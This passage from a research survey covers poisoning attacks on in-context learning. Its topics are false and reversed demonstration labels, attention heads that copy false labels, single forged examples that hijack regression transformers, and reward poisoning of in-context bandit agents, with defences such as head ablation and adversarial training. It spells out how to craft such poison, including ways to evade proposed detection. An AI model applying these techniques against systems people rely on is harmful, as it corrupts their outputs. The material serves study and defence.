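The two results are compatible because random labels support no particular rule, whereas reversed labels all support the same false one. On a task with two classes, a random label is right half the time, so random labels contradict one another and the model relies on what it learned in pretraining.

The Bayesian account of in-context learning illustrates how random and reversed labels differ in effect. As an invented example, suppose a model starts out treating the honest rule as 1,000 times as likely as the reversed one, and each label is three times as likely under the rule it fits. Sixteen random labels, eight for each rule, cancel out and leave the odds at 1,000 to 1. Four reversed labels lower the odds to about 12 to 1, and 16 make the reversed rule about 43,000 times as likely as the honest one.

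Random labels still show the model which answers are possible. When Min and colleagues used random English words as labels instead, models that predict the label directly from the text lost a further 5 to 16 points. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes two groups of attention heads that fit this finding. One attends to the demonstration labels, helps the model recognise the possible answers and is fairly similar across tasks. The other attends mainly to the query and is more specific to each task. Random labels would still give the first group the information it uses.

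The effect of wrong labels also depends on model size. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, reversed labels hardly affected the smallest models and reduced the original GPT-3 to about chance, but not below it. GPT-3 was the largest model Min and colleagues tested, so their study included no model known to adopt a reversed rule. Even so, when they made every label wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification.

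Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions, weakened the effect of reversed labels in Google's PaLM models. The accuracy of untuned versions fell as low as 31%, while tuned versions did not fall below chance. But tuning does not reliably protect a model, since text-davinci-002 was susceptible even though it also belongs to a tuned family.

Newer small models are clearly vulnerable to reversed labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) measured the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the SST2 film reviews as 92.5% with eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% with eight reversed ones. A single reversed demonstration lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on sentiment tasks. Random labels, the baseline for ICLPoison, are therefore a mild form of label poisoning, and reversed labels would have been harder to beat.

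### Reading the answer before the last layer

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) investigated where in a model false labels change the answer. The 11 models they tested are now old (the most recent is Llama2-7B), but later work on false demonstrations builds on their method.

Each model received up to 40 demonstrations from 14 classification datasets. In the false prompts, the labels were shifted consistently, so that all sports articles might carry the label "business". With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with false labels than with correct ones. The loss was 15 points with random labels and 12 points when half the labels were correct. GPT-J chose the particular false label that the demonstrations had taught about twice as often as it did without demonstrations, which suggests that its errors were not just random.

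To see the answer forming, Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's readout to a hidden state from an intermediate layer:

token scores at layer ℓ = W · LayerNorm(hidden state of the last token at layer ℓ)

W is the matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer, and LayerNorm rescales the hidden state. The method needs no extra training, but it detects an answer only if the answer is already in a form the readout can use.

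In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false demonstrations, but it diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layers, which were nearly the same for every dataset. In GPT-J, the gap reached half its final size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with true demonstrations and fell with false ones. On all but one dataset, stopping GPT-J at layer 16 gave better answers to prompts with false demonstrations than running the whole model. Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking", a word that researchers now use mostly for needlessly long written reasoning.

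They then removed either the attention heads or the MLPs from the late layers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | False labels, full model | False, no late heads | False, no late MLPs | Correct labels, full model | Correct, no late heads | Correct, no late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
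| GPT-NeoX-20B | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

In GPT-J, attention causes most of the accuracy loss that arises in the late layers. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, removing the late attention heads did not help at all. The late layers also account for only part of GPT-J's total loss. With all layers after layer 16 removed, its accuracy was still 16 points lower with false labels than with correct ones, compared with 28 points lower in the full model.

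The pattern, in which accuracy rises and then falls across the layers, depends on the model having some knowledge from pretraining. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with the letters A and B and reversed those labels, the early layers did no better than chance, since nothing in pretraining links a good review to the letter A. The pattern also varied with the wording of the prompt, appearing in ten of 15 formats on SST2.

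### Heads that copy false labels

Halawi and colleagues suspected that some attention heads in late layers find earlier inputs of the same class as the query and copy their labels. They call these false induction heads, which match inputs by similar meaning, whereas ordinary induction heads match identical tokens. In a toy task with plants, sports and animals, one such head attended to the false label "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" when the query was "beet".

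They scored each head by how selectively it does this:

score = attention to labels of same-class demonstrations − (attention to all other labels) / (number of classes − 1)

Scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers. This is only a correlation, so Halawi and colleagues set to zero the outputs of the five GPT-J heads that scored highest on the toy task, about 1% of the model's heads. Across the 14 real datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between true and false demonstrations by an average of 38.9%, while accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads had little effect on accuracy with false labels and sometimes widened the gap.

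The heads were chosen on one task and tested on others, so the result is unlikely to be an artifact of how they were chosen. But Halawi and colleagues removed individual heads only in GPT-J, the model where attention in the late layers mattered most.

### From copied labels to copied rules

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) later found a similar process in newer models, using a false rule that requires more than copying. In its demonstrations, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", every sum is one too high. All six models tested learned to add the extra one, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 did so almost perfectly after eight demonstrations. The models couldn't copy the answer to the final sum because it never appeared earlier in these test prompts.

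Ye and colleagues traced the process in Gemma-2 9B by copying values from a run on correct sums into particular paths of a run on false ones. In their interpretation, early layers compute the ordinary sum. When the model processes a false answer in a demonstration, one group of heads records how it differs from the expected answer. At the final equals sign, a second group retrieves this difference and applies it to the new sum, and heads in the last two layers combine the results.

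When each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, Gemma-2 gave the false answer on 86% of prompts. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six heads from the second group, the rate fell to 0% and the model answered every sum correctly. Replacing six random heads changed little. The researchers found the same groups of heads in Llama-2, Llama-3 and, less clearly, Mistral.

This effect is much larger than in GPT-J, but the intervention was also stronger. Halawi and colleagues deleted the heads' outputs, while Ye and colleagues replaced them with outputs from a prompt with correct sums, which may have indicated the honest rule. A defender who has only the poisoned prompt cannot make this replacement.

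### One false demonstration among several true ones

In these experiments, false demonstrations contradict information the model learned in training. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) instead studies tasks that the model can solve only by using the demonstrations. In one task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model must infer which. A poisoned prompt might contain "8 ? 6 = 14", "3 ? 5 = 8", "7 ? 2 = 5" and "9 ? 4 = 13", where the third line uses subtraction and the others use addition. The other task uses invented words for colours and objects, and one demonstration gives the wrong colour.

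Jiao and colleagues tested two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models did no better than chance without demonstrations and scored between 82% and 99% with four correct ones. Making one demonstration false lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 points in the worst case. The damage persisted when the prompt contained seven correct demonstrations and one false one, although the prompts asked the models to reason step by step. It also varied with the false demonstration's position.

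The models often adopted the false rule. In the arithmetic task, 81% of the answers that changed from right to wrong in Qwen3-4B used the false operator, as did 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. If the models had picked between the two wrong operators at random, about half would have used it.

Jiao and colleagues first looked for the rules with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. The probes detected both the true and the false operator from the early and middle layers onwards. This is limited evidence of an internal conflict, because the probes learned to detect whether an operator appeared anywhere in the demonstrations, including the wrong ones. They could give the same result for a model that encoded the false operator but did not use it to answer.

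The logit lens is more informative here. Jiao and colleagues changed the final question so that the model had to name the operator. Neither operator had a noticeable probability until the late layers, where both rose. In their main example, the last layer shown gave the true operator a probability of 39% and the false one 22%. The false operator thus received 36% of their combined probability, although only one in four demonstrations supported it.

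### Where the conflict begins and how it ends

Jiao and colleagues propose that some heads create the conflict and others fail to resolve it. To find the first kind, which they call vulnerability heads, they measured two quantities at the last token of the query. One is the average attention a head gives to a demonstration. The other is how much the head's output changes when that demonstration becomes false:

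sensitivity = ‖ output with false demonstration − output with true one ‖ / ‖ output with true one ‖

The vulnerability score is the product of the two. In Qwen3-4B, high scores were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

The second kind, susceptible heads, lie mostly in late layers. To identify them, Jiao and colleagues calculated how much more each head's output directly raises the score of the true rule than that of the false one. A head is susceptible if this difference shrinks sharply when one demonstration becomes false.

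They then disabled 5, 8 or 10 heads of each kind and tested the models on poisoned arithmetic prompts. The table gives the relative change in accuracy, in per cent, for 5, 8 and 10 disabled heads, in that order.

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6 / 4.9 / 8.5 | 10.3 / 8.4 / 8.2 | −0.9 / −2.3 / −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9 / 0.9 / 1.6 | 1.6 / 1.9 / 1.9 | −0.4 / −2.1 / −4.2 |
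| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 / 11.1 / 8.2 | 0.9 / 4.3 / 1.3 | −0.7 / −2.2 / −4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 / 4.6 / 2.0 | 1.3 / 2.0 / 1.4 | −0.9 / −2.6 / −4.9 |

Two of the 24 results for the chosen heads show the paper's headline gain of more than 10%, and the average gain is about 4%. If a model's accuracy had dropped from 90% to 74%, a relative gain of 4% would restore about 3 of the 16 lost points. In each family, the larger model's best gain was lower than the smaller model's, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

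Disabling vulnerability heads also made the damage depend less on the false demonstration's position, reducing the variance between positions by 12 to 23%. In Qwen3-4B, disabling them lowered the susceptibility scores of the strongest late heads more than disabling random heads did, which suggests that the early heads feed the late ones.

The evidence does not fully support the names of the two groups. A head that correctly reads a demonstration and passes on its rule should change its output when the rule changes, so it would get a high vulnerability score even though it is useful. Likewise, a late head that weighs the evidence should prefer the true rule less strongly when one demonstration in four contradicts it. Testing the same ablations on clean prompts would help separate harmful heads from useful ones, but Jiao and colleagues do not report such a test.

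### Removal as evidence

If removing an attention head raises accuracy on poisoned prompts more than removing comparable heads does, that head contributed to the errors on those prompts. Attention patterns and probes alone cannot establish this. The removal test does not show what the head computes or whether the errors began there.

The details of an ablation test can change its result, as Huang (2026) found with GPT-2 small in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*. A transformer mixes the outputs of all attention heads in a layer before adding them to the hidden state. Existing code that Huang examined set values to zero after this mixing, so it deleted parts of many heads at once. Its top five heads were completely different from those picked by the corrected code.

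Huang's corrected test identified five attention heads that mattered far more for a copying task on new examples than random heads or other heads from the same layers did. But removing the five heads also hurt arithmetic, and a larger run gave no good evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. A head can pass a comparison with random heads simply because it is important for many tasks.

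Halawi et al. and Jiao et al. both compared their chosen heads with random ones, but neither describes a control matched by layer. This matters because the chosen heads cluster at particular depths. Halawi et al. also acknowledge that setting a head's output to zero can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Yin and Steinhardt avoided this by replacing outputs with their averages, although their main result also held with zeros.

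Halawi and colleagues did not check whether their five heads also act as function-vector heads, an overlap that Yin and Steinhardt had to control for. But the five are probably not among GPT-J's main function-vector heads, since removing them lowered accuracy with correct demonstrations by only 1.3 points, and removing the main function-vector heads should have lowered it much more.

Some heads matter on more than one task. In Qwen3-4B, ten of the 20 most susceptible heads were the same for arithmetic and invented words, compared with four of the top 20 vulnerability heads. Disabling ten susceptible heads chosen on the invented words improved performance on poisoned arithmetic by an average of 3.8% across the models. However, both tasks involve finding a simple rule. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) compared different kinds of conflict between a text and a model's memory,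 and half of the strongest heads that pushed the model towards the text in one kind pushed it towards memory in another.

### Removing heads as a defence

A defender with access to a model's weights could disable such heads permanently. On the evidence so far, this would recover only part of the lost accuracy, and the defender would have to find the heads separately for each model. The side effects also differ between models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that removing heads that copy tokens also hurt performance on translation and synonym tasks in Pythia, but did not affect synonym accuracy in Llama-2-7B.

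Ye and colleagues report that the six heads that carry the false addition rule also help Gemma-2 with simple ciphers and with addition in base 8, where "25 + 16 = 43" is correct. Demonstrations of a false rule may look no different from demonstrations of an unfamiliar one. Removing the heads would make the model harder to mislead but worse at learning unusual rules that a user wants it to follow.

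Leaving the heads in place and comparing the model's early answer with its final one may be safer. If the two differ sharply, a person could review the prompt. In a preliminary test on GPT-NeoX, Halawi and colleagues found that stopping at layer 20 also improved accuracy on prompts with an injected instruction, so the comparison might catch more than false labels. But it would raise false alarms whenever a user deliberately redefined the labels.

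An attacker who knew of this check could choose tasks on which the model has no early answer to compare, like the tasks Jiao and colleagues used. If the defender disabled some heads instead, the attacker could test different forms and positions of poison on a copy of the modified model and keep whatever still worked. Poison with correct labels, as in ICLAttack, might avoid both defences, because it contains no false answer for these heads to copy and need not contradict what the model has learned about ordinary inputs.

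## One false example in transformers trained on linear regression

Predicting exactly what a false demonstration will do requires knowing how the model learns from its demonstrations, and studies of attention heads have found only parts of that process in language models. Transformers trained only on linear regression are easier to analyse. For the simplest of them, researchers have derived the complete learning algorithm, which makes it possible to calculate the effect of a false example by hand.

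### A model with a known formula

To create a regression task, the researcher draws a hidden list of weights w and some random inputs x, and gives each input the label w · x. The model reads several labelled inputs and then predicts the label of a final input, the query. Every prompt has new weights, so the model must learn from the examples in the prompt. In the version from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), which later studies adopted, each input is a list of 20 random numbers. The best method for these tasks is least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples.

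The simplest model used for these tasks is a linear transformer with a single attention layer and no softmax. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, trained layers of this kind and found that the learned weights matched the ones they had constructed by hand to perform one step of gradient descent. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, then proved that training reaches such a solution from suitable starting weights, and derived its exact form. If the numbers in each input are independent and have a variance of 1, the prediction is

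ŷ = c · (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query), where c = 1 / (1 + (d + 1)/N)

Here M is the number of examples in the prompt, d is the number of values in each input, and N is the number of examples in each training prompt. Each example contributes its label multiplied by its similarity to the query. The factor c shrinks the prediction because an average over few examples is unreliable. It is about 0.66 when d = 20 and N = 40, and approaches 1 as N grows.

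### Forcing any prediction

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves that an attacker can make this model predict any number by replacing one example. The paper calls this a hijacking attack, which is a targeted attack in the usual sense.

The proof only rearranges the formula. Suppose the attacker replaces example k and wants the prediction z. Then the new example must satisfy

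y_k (x_k · x_query) = M · z / c − Σ_{i≠k} yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query)

The attacker knows everything on the right-hand side. In a label attack, the attacker keeps an ordinary input x_k and finds the label by dividing by the input's similarity to the query, which is never exactly zero for random inputs. In a feature attack, the attacker keeps any nonzero label, points the input along the query, and scales it to give the required product. The result holds at every stage of training and for every position in the prompt.

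In a one-dimensional example with c = 1 and a true slope of 2, the inputs 1, −1, 1, −1 have labels 2, −2, 2, −2. Each label times its input is 2, so the average is 2 and the model correctly predicts 2 for the query 1. To force a prediction of −10 by changing only the last label, an attacker must make the four products add up to −40. The three unchanged examples contribute 6, so the last must contribute −46. Its input is −1, so its label must change from −2 to 46.

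With 40 such examples, the products must add up to −400. The 39 clean examples contribute 78, so the last must contribute −478, which requires a forged label of 478. The table also shows what happens if the attacker changes the last input instead, or if the system rejects any label above 5.

| | 4 examples | 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Forged label that forces −10 (input stays −1) | 46 | 478 |
| Forged input that forces −10 (label stays −2) | 23 | 239 |
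| Lowest prediction if the forged label is at most 5 (input stays −1) | 0.25 | 1.8 |

The attacker needs to know the query, the other examples and the model's weights. ICLPoison requires much less knowledge, but it doesn't let the attacker choose the model's answer.

### Why the formula is fragile

The model cannot ignore the label 46 among labels of 2 and −2, the way a person probably would, because the formula has no step that compares an example with the others and discounts it if it doesn't fit.

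Least squares has the same weakness. *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism* (2025) explains that its prediction is also a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. In the example with four inputs, least squares also predicts −10 once the last label is 46. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that one observation can dominate a least-squares fit because the fit squares its error, and that minimising absolute errors avoids this. The four examples imply slopes of 2, 2, 2 and −46. Minimising absolute errors picks their median, which is 2, so the forged label has no effect.

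This protection does not extend to forged inputs. *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs* (2026) notes that the Huber loss, which counts small errors quadratically and large ones linearly, caps the influence of a wrong label but not of an extreme input. The same is true of absolute errors. If the attacker replaces the last example with an input of 4 and a label of −40, the fit returns a slope of −10 because the large input outweighs the three honest examples.

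If a system caps both labels and inputs, one forged example can do only limited damage, and a longer context reduces that damage further. With labels capped at 5 and the inputs unchanged, the attacker can pull the prediction down to 0.25 in a prompt of four examples, but only to 1.8 in a prompt of 40. A longer context doesn't help if the number of forged examples grows in proportion. Four forged labels out of 40 lower the prediction to 1.3, and so do 40 out of 400.

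### Attacks on deeper models

Anwar and colleagues also attacked transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, which includes the softmax and MLPs that the linear model lacks. The main model had eight layers and about 6.4 million parameters, and it read 40 examples with 20 values per input. Nobody has a formula for these models, so the researchers used gradients to search for forged examples. They started the chosen inputs or labels at zero and adjusted them over 100 steps to bring the prediction closer to the target, the answer that a different set of weights would give.

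Changing a single input was enough to bring the prediction very close to the target. Label attacks usually had to change several labels, whereas changing one is always enough in the linear transformer. Changing both the input and the label of an example worked slightly better than changing the input alone.

The formula for the linear model suggests why inputs are easier to exploit. Suppose an attacker wants to move the prediction by 6.3, the typical difference between the answers to two random tasks. With 40 examples and 20 values per input, the attacker would have to change a single label by roughly 86, or 19 times the labels' usual spread. A forged input can point in the same direction as the query, so the attacker needs to change each of its 20 values by only about four times the usual spread.

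Part of the difference may come from the search. When Anwar and colleagues attacked least squares in the same way, changing one label was also much less effective than changing one input. But the least-squares prediction is linear in the labels, so a large enough change to one label can produce any prediction. The search must have stopped before finding a large enough change. The deeper transformers may likewise be more vulnerable to a single false label than the experiments suggest.

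As the formula predicts, models trained and tested with more examples in their contexts were harder to hijack when the attacker forged a fixed number of examples, but not when the attacker forged a fixed share of them. Among models with two to 16 layers, those with more layers were not consistently harder to hijack.

### Training on forged examples

Adversarial training can teach these models to discount forged examples, which they don't learn to do by default. For each training prompt, Anwar and colleagues ran an attack of five gradient steps against the current model, then trained the model on the poisoned prompt. They did this either from the start of training or as fine-tuning after normal training. Fine-tuning worked about as well with a fifth as many adversarial training steps.

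Models trained against three altered examples also resisted attacks that altered seven, especially when the attacks changed inputs. But training against false labels helped only modestly against false inputs, and vice versa. Training against false labels moderately reduced accuracy on clean prompts, while training against false inputs reduced it very little.

Anwar and colleagues call this success surprising because statisticians have found it hard to design regression methods that withstand an attacker who can corrupt both inputs and labels. However, the tests used the same kind of gradient search as the training, only with more steps. That search failed to find single-label attacks on least squares, even though such attacks certainly exist, so a better search might also defeat the trained models.

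Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, object that the theorem lets the attacker change an example without limit, while real prompts consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. They therefore limited how far each input can move and trained the one-layer linear model against such attacks. They proved an upper bound on its error that depends on

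√(altered examples in the test) / (altered examples in training)

If an attacker alters four times as many examples, the developer needs only twice as many altered examples in training to keep this ratio constant. The bound describes how the error scales but doesn't give exact thresholds, so it can't be used to predict that training on three altered examples will protect against seven. It does help explain why a model can withstand more altered examples than it was trained on.

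*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also uses adversarial training, to defend against false rewards. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) studied evasion rather than poisoning, with altered queries and clean examples. Kumano proved that a deep enough linear transformer can learn to resist altered queries even on new tasks, but that the training can lower accuracy on clean queries however much data is available. It is not known whether the loss of accuracy that Anwar and colleagues measured for label attacks is also unavoidable.

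### Comparing algorithms through their failures

Anwar and colleagues also used forged examples to test which algorithm the deeper models had learned. If two models learn from examples in the same way, an example that makes one predict −10 should make the other predict −10 too.

They first tried the forged examples from the theorem, which assumes a single step of gradient descent. On linear transformers they trained themselves, these examples produced the target almost exactly. On the GPT-2-style models, an attacker could use the same examples to cause large errors but not to produce the target. This is good evidence that these models don't perform a single gradient step.

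When Anwar and colleagues built feature attacks against the transformers, least squares made very different predictions from theirs on the same prompts. But when the attacks were built against least squares, some of the transformers and least squares made similar predictions. The transformers therefore appear to share some weaknesses with least squares and to have others of their own. For label attacks, this asymmetry appeared only in the models with 12 and 16 layers.

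Attacks often failed to transfer between large models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They transferred well between models with three or six layers, and less well as the number of layers grew. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the same training recipe may produce different learning algorithms. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) offers some support, since separate training runs of one small transformer may have produced models that compute the least-squares answer in different ways. However, the trend with depth is based on only a few trained models, and the 16-layer ones behaved unusually throughout.

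The transfers may also have failed because forged examples contain extreme values that were absent from the training data. Two models could use the same method on ordinary prompts and still respond differently to such values, because training never required them to agree there. The predictions of the transformers and least squares did diverge more as the target moved further from the honest answer, as one would expect if the transformers approximate least squares only within their training range.

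Large errors can also occur without an attacker. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), a 12-layer transformer solved least-squares problems well, but its squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸ when the scale of the problem increased tenfold. The squared error of gradient descent grows only a hundredfold when the labels become ten times as large, so the transformer had evidently not learned a method that works at any scale.

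The transfer tests therefore show that these models respond to attacks differently from the textbook algorithms. They don't show which algorithm the models use on unpoisoned prompts, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the models' internal computations. A fairer comparison would restrict the forged examples to values common in training and check whether attacks still fail to transfer.

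### True examples that mislead

An attacker may not need false examples. GPT-2 normally completes a sentence about Rafael Nadal's best sport with "tennis". In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) preceded that sentence with copies of a true statement that Nadal is not good at basketball. The 12-layer version switched to "basketball" after two copies, the 24-layer version after eight and the 36-layer version after 11.

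Li and colleagues model this as a classification task with the labels 1 and −1. The attacker takes an input that closely resembles the query but lies just across the true class boundary, so its correct label is the opposite of the query's. The prompt contains this example N times. Because the input is so similar to the query, its label strongly influences the prediction.

Unlike the regression models, these models have prior knowledge to set against the examples. The hidden weights of the training tasks cluster around a typical direction, and the model starts from that direction before it reads the prompt. A linear transformer with L layers can then perform L steps of gradient descent on the examples. The best step size is smaller for deeper models and for models trained on longer prompts. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Li and colleagues derive the bound

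error ≤ c₁ − c₂ (1 − a/L)^L

where a is proportional to N · d/n, and n is the number of examples in a training prompt. The bound falls as L increases, so depth helps. But the benefit levels off quickly. If a is 0.5, for instance, the term (1 − a/L)^L is 0.50 with one layer, 0.56 with two and 0.60 with eight, and it can never exceed 0.61. Doubling the length of the training prompts halves a and raises the one-layer value to 0.75. By this bound, longer training prompts can do more than any number of extra layers.

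In experiments with linear transformers, accuracy fell towards 50% as the number of misleading examples grew, but it fell more slowly in deeper models and in models trained on longer prompts. The GPT-2 results also fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of depth because the deeper versions of GPT-2 are also wider.

Two differences may explain why depth helps here, although Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Their attacker tunes the forged values to each model and can choose more extreme ones if a model is less affected, whereas the attacker in Li and colleagues' theory repeats one ordinary example, whatever the model's depth. Li and colleagues' models can also use prior knowledge, and smaller steps keep them closer to it. In the regression tasks, the hidden weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so the model has no prior answer to stay close to. Depth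 may therefore reduce the effect of misleading text that an attacker has not tuned to the model, without stopping an attacker who can tune it.

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) argues that robustness increases with the size of the attention heads, and reports results from 21 pretrained models that broadly agree. But the paper studies a shift in the whole distribution of tasks, not a forged example. Its argument also starts from a lemma that equates a one-layer linear transformer with ridge regression, a variant of least squares. Ridge regression inverts a matrix computed from the prompt, whereas the trained one-layer model multiplies by a factor fixed during training. For these reasons, the study is weak evidence that larger models would resist the attacks described here.

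### How much carries over to language models

The theorem does not apply to language models. In regression, an attacker can replace the label 2 with 478, but a demonstration for a sentiment classifier has to be labelled "positive" or "negative", so the attacker cannot make a label arbitrarily extreme. Researchers also debate how far pretrained language models use gradient descent in context, as *From Words to Numbers* (2024) notes, and even the deeper regression models depart from the formula.

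Even the benefit of a longer context may not carry over fully to language models. In the linear model, the influence of one false example with limited values is inversely proportional to the number of examples. In Jiao and colleagues' tests on language models, one false demonstration among seven correct ones still did damage. A model that chooses between a few possible rules need not average over its examples as the regression model does.

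The results on adversarial training have more direct support. Fu and colleagues trained five language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests that ended in short adversarial suffixes, and the models also became more resistant to much longer ones. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) extended the regression theory to training that alters a model's token vectors instead of its text. The modified training method they derived from it gave six language models a better balance between resistance and usefulness. These experiments show that the theory can lead to useful defences, but they tested jailbreaks, so they don't show that language models process false demonstrations as linear transformers do.

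The theorem is most relevant to systems that learn from numbers in their context, such as sensor readings, prices or table rows, where a single forged entry could have a similar effect. Language models can also perform regression on numerical examples, so a researcher could test them directly by raising one label in the prompt step by step and recording the prediction. If the prediction kept rising in proportion to the label, the model would have the weakness that the theorem describes. If the prediction levelled off or returned to its original value, the model would be discounting the outlier.

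## Poisoned rewards in models that learn to act from context

Some models use the numbers in their context to decide what to do next. The simplest problem of this kind is a bandit, a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards. For example, a news site that wants clicks learns how popular an article is only by showing it to readers. It has to balance trying articles it knows little about against showing the one that looks best so far. Researchers measure how much a learner loses as its regret:

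regret = sum over rounds of (average reward of the best option − average reward of the chosen option)

In in-context reinforcement learning, a model reads the record of past choices and rewards and picks the next option without changing its weights. Its choices improve as the record grows, a property that *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls in-context improvement. In reward poisoning, an attacker falsifies some of the rewards in the record.

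### What the model infers from the record

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They generated many five-option bandits, drew each option's average reward at random between 0 and 1, and added noise to the rewards with a standard deviation of 0.3. For each bandit, they produced a record of up to 500 choices and trained a small transformer to predict the best option from the record at every length.

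In a new bandit problem, DPT starts with an empty record. It samples an option from its predicted probabilities, adds the choice and the reward to the record, and repeats. Early predictions are uncertain, so the model tries many options, although nobody trained it to explore. Its regret matched that of the standard algorithms.

One of these algorithms is Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability for every possible bandit, draws one bandit and plays the option that is best in it. Lee and colleagues prove that an ideal DPT chooses with the same probabilities:

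p(option a | record) = total probability, given the record, of all bandits in which a is best

This resembles the latent-concept account of in-context learning, with the bandit as the unstated task. As in that account, the proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly.

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that real models deviate from this ideal. In the standard bandit, only the number of times each option was chosen and its total reward should matter. But sorting the record by reward, or replacing an option's rewards with others that had the same average, systematically shifted DPT's probabilities. Making the model insensitive to order did not prevent the shifts caused by replacing rewards. Each test used 5,000 bandits and could detect small shifts, so the deviations may be small. Still, an attacker might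 be able to influence such a model without changing any option's average reward.

### Why a few false rewards do lasting damage

In an invented example, a learner has tried options A and B four times each, and an attacker has lowered two of A's rewards by 0.5.

| | Rewards of A | Average of A | Rewards of B | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.50 |
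| Poisoned record | 0.6, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.50 |

B now looks better than A. Two more honest rewards of 0.7 would raise A's average to 0.53 and correct the mistake, but a learner that always picks the option that looks best will never try A again. Each further choice of B yields an honest reward of about 0.5, so the learner's estimate of B stays near 0.5 and it learns nothing new about A. After 100 more rounds, it has lost about 20 points of reward because of two false entries. A learner using Thompson sampling would occasionally try A again, but less often than it should.

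In a fixed set of demonstrations, correct examples can outweigh a false one. When a learner chooses its own actions, false rewards also affect which accurate evidence it gathers later. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed how little an attacker then needs to change the rewards to manipulate two standard algorithms. The attacker wants the learner to keep choosing one poor option, so it lowers the reward whenever the learner chooses another. This makes the other choices rare, so the attacker seldom has to intervene again. The total change to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles the main part of that total. If the attacker raised the poor option's rewards instead, it would have to change the reward in nearly every round.

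### Training the agent and its attackers together

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović train DPT to withstand false rewards. They use the same five-option bandits, with 500 rounds per run. In each round, the attacker can falsify the reward with probability ε, which is 0.4 in the main tests. The basic attacker adds a fixed positive or negative amount to each option's reward and aims to minimise the true reward the agent collects.

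The attacker's budget B limits the size of these five shifts taken together:

√(shift₁² + … + shift₅²) ≤ B

During training this is a soft limit, enforced by a penalty. With the usual budget of 3, the attacker could lower one option's rewards by 3 or shift all five options' rewards by about 1.3. These changes are large, since the options' true average rewards differ by at most 1. The budget doesn't limit how many rewards are false, and a run contains about 200 false rewards.

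The adversarially trained version, AT-DPT, starts as an ordinary DPT. Sasnauskas and colleagues then set up 200 bandits, each with its own attacker, and repeat three steps:

1. The agent plays all the bandits while the attackers falsify rewards.
2. Each attacker adjusts its shifts by trial and error to reduce the agent's true reward.
3. The agent trains on the poisoned records to predict the option that is truly best.

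The agent never learns which rewards were false, but its training labels are always correct. Adversarial training also helped the regression transformers, but they only had to predict a number from a given set of examples, whereas AT-DPT has to keep collecting useful evidence during the attack. The defence needs no separate filter for the record, because resisting false rewards is part of how the model learns from it.

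### Regret with and without an attack

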